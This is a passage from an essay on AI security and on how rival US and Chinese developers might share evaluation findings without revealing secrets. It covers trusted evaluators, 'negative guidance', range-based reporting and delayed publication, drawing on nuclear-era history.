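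The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in a December essay for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. An American monopoly on these weaknesses would be short if Chinese developers soon found them too, but each government would then have to wonder how much the other had found.

### Ways to reveal less

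An evaluator whom both sides trust could look at everything and report only a conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published mixed results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while two other OpenAI models were more vulnerable to misuse. Anthropic's willingness to publish a result that favours its competitor is encouraging. But anyone could already use most of these models, so the tests exposed few secrets.

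An evaluator of unreleased models would know secrets worth stealing. Britain has the skills but is an American ally, and a country that both the United States and China trusted might not have enough experts. The state being inspected would also worry that some of the evaluators were spies, as Iraq did about UN weapons inspectors.

Evaluators could also give very limited answers. From the early 1970s, American scientists helped France improve its nuclear warheads without handing over designs. French scientists described their approach, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", or sometimes "20 questions", and used it to get around legal limits on sharing weapons technology. A Chinese developer could similarly describe how it planned to contain its agents, and an American engineer could say only whether the plan had a serious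 flaw.

However, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so the two sides would have to limit the number of questions too. The method also puts the risk on the side that describes its plan, since that side reveals its approach before it gets any help.

A developer could publish test results as a pass or fail, or as a range instead of an exact score. This works better for safeguards than for abilities. A rival learns little about how strong the model is from "the safeguards met the agreed standard", but a good deal from "the model failed the test for dangerous hacking ability".

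Reporting ranges can also reveal that the race is close, which is when a decisive race is most dangerous. If both countries' best models fall in the same range, each government learns that the other is close. An evaluator who knew both scores could announce only large gaps, but then silence would reveal a close race. To make silence less informative, the evaluator could also withhold a random half of the large gaps. If large and small gaps were equally common, silence would then raise the estimated chance of a close race from 50 to only 67 per cent. But half of the reassuring results would go unreported, and few governments would like that.

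Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest disclosing more early on, while nobody knows what will work, and less once a small lead could decide the race. Research on the atomic bomb roughly followed this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As success began to seem more likely, American scientists started concealing their results.

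In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A Chinese cryptographer who read Anthropic's results in July and then saw nothing more could have drawn a similar conclusion, even before newspapers reported the NSA's request.

Developers could make such silences less revealing by agreeing in advance to publish every finding of a certain kind after a fixed delay, perhaps a year. Several months of silence would then be normal. Developers could also use the delay to warn the people who maintain the world's encryption, in China as well as the United States. But replacing encryption everywhere takes many years, and a developer that found a practical way to break it would have to miss the deadline or publish while banks and hospitals were still exposed.
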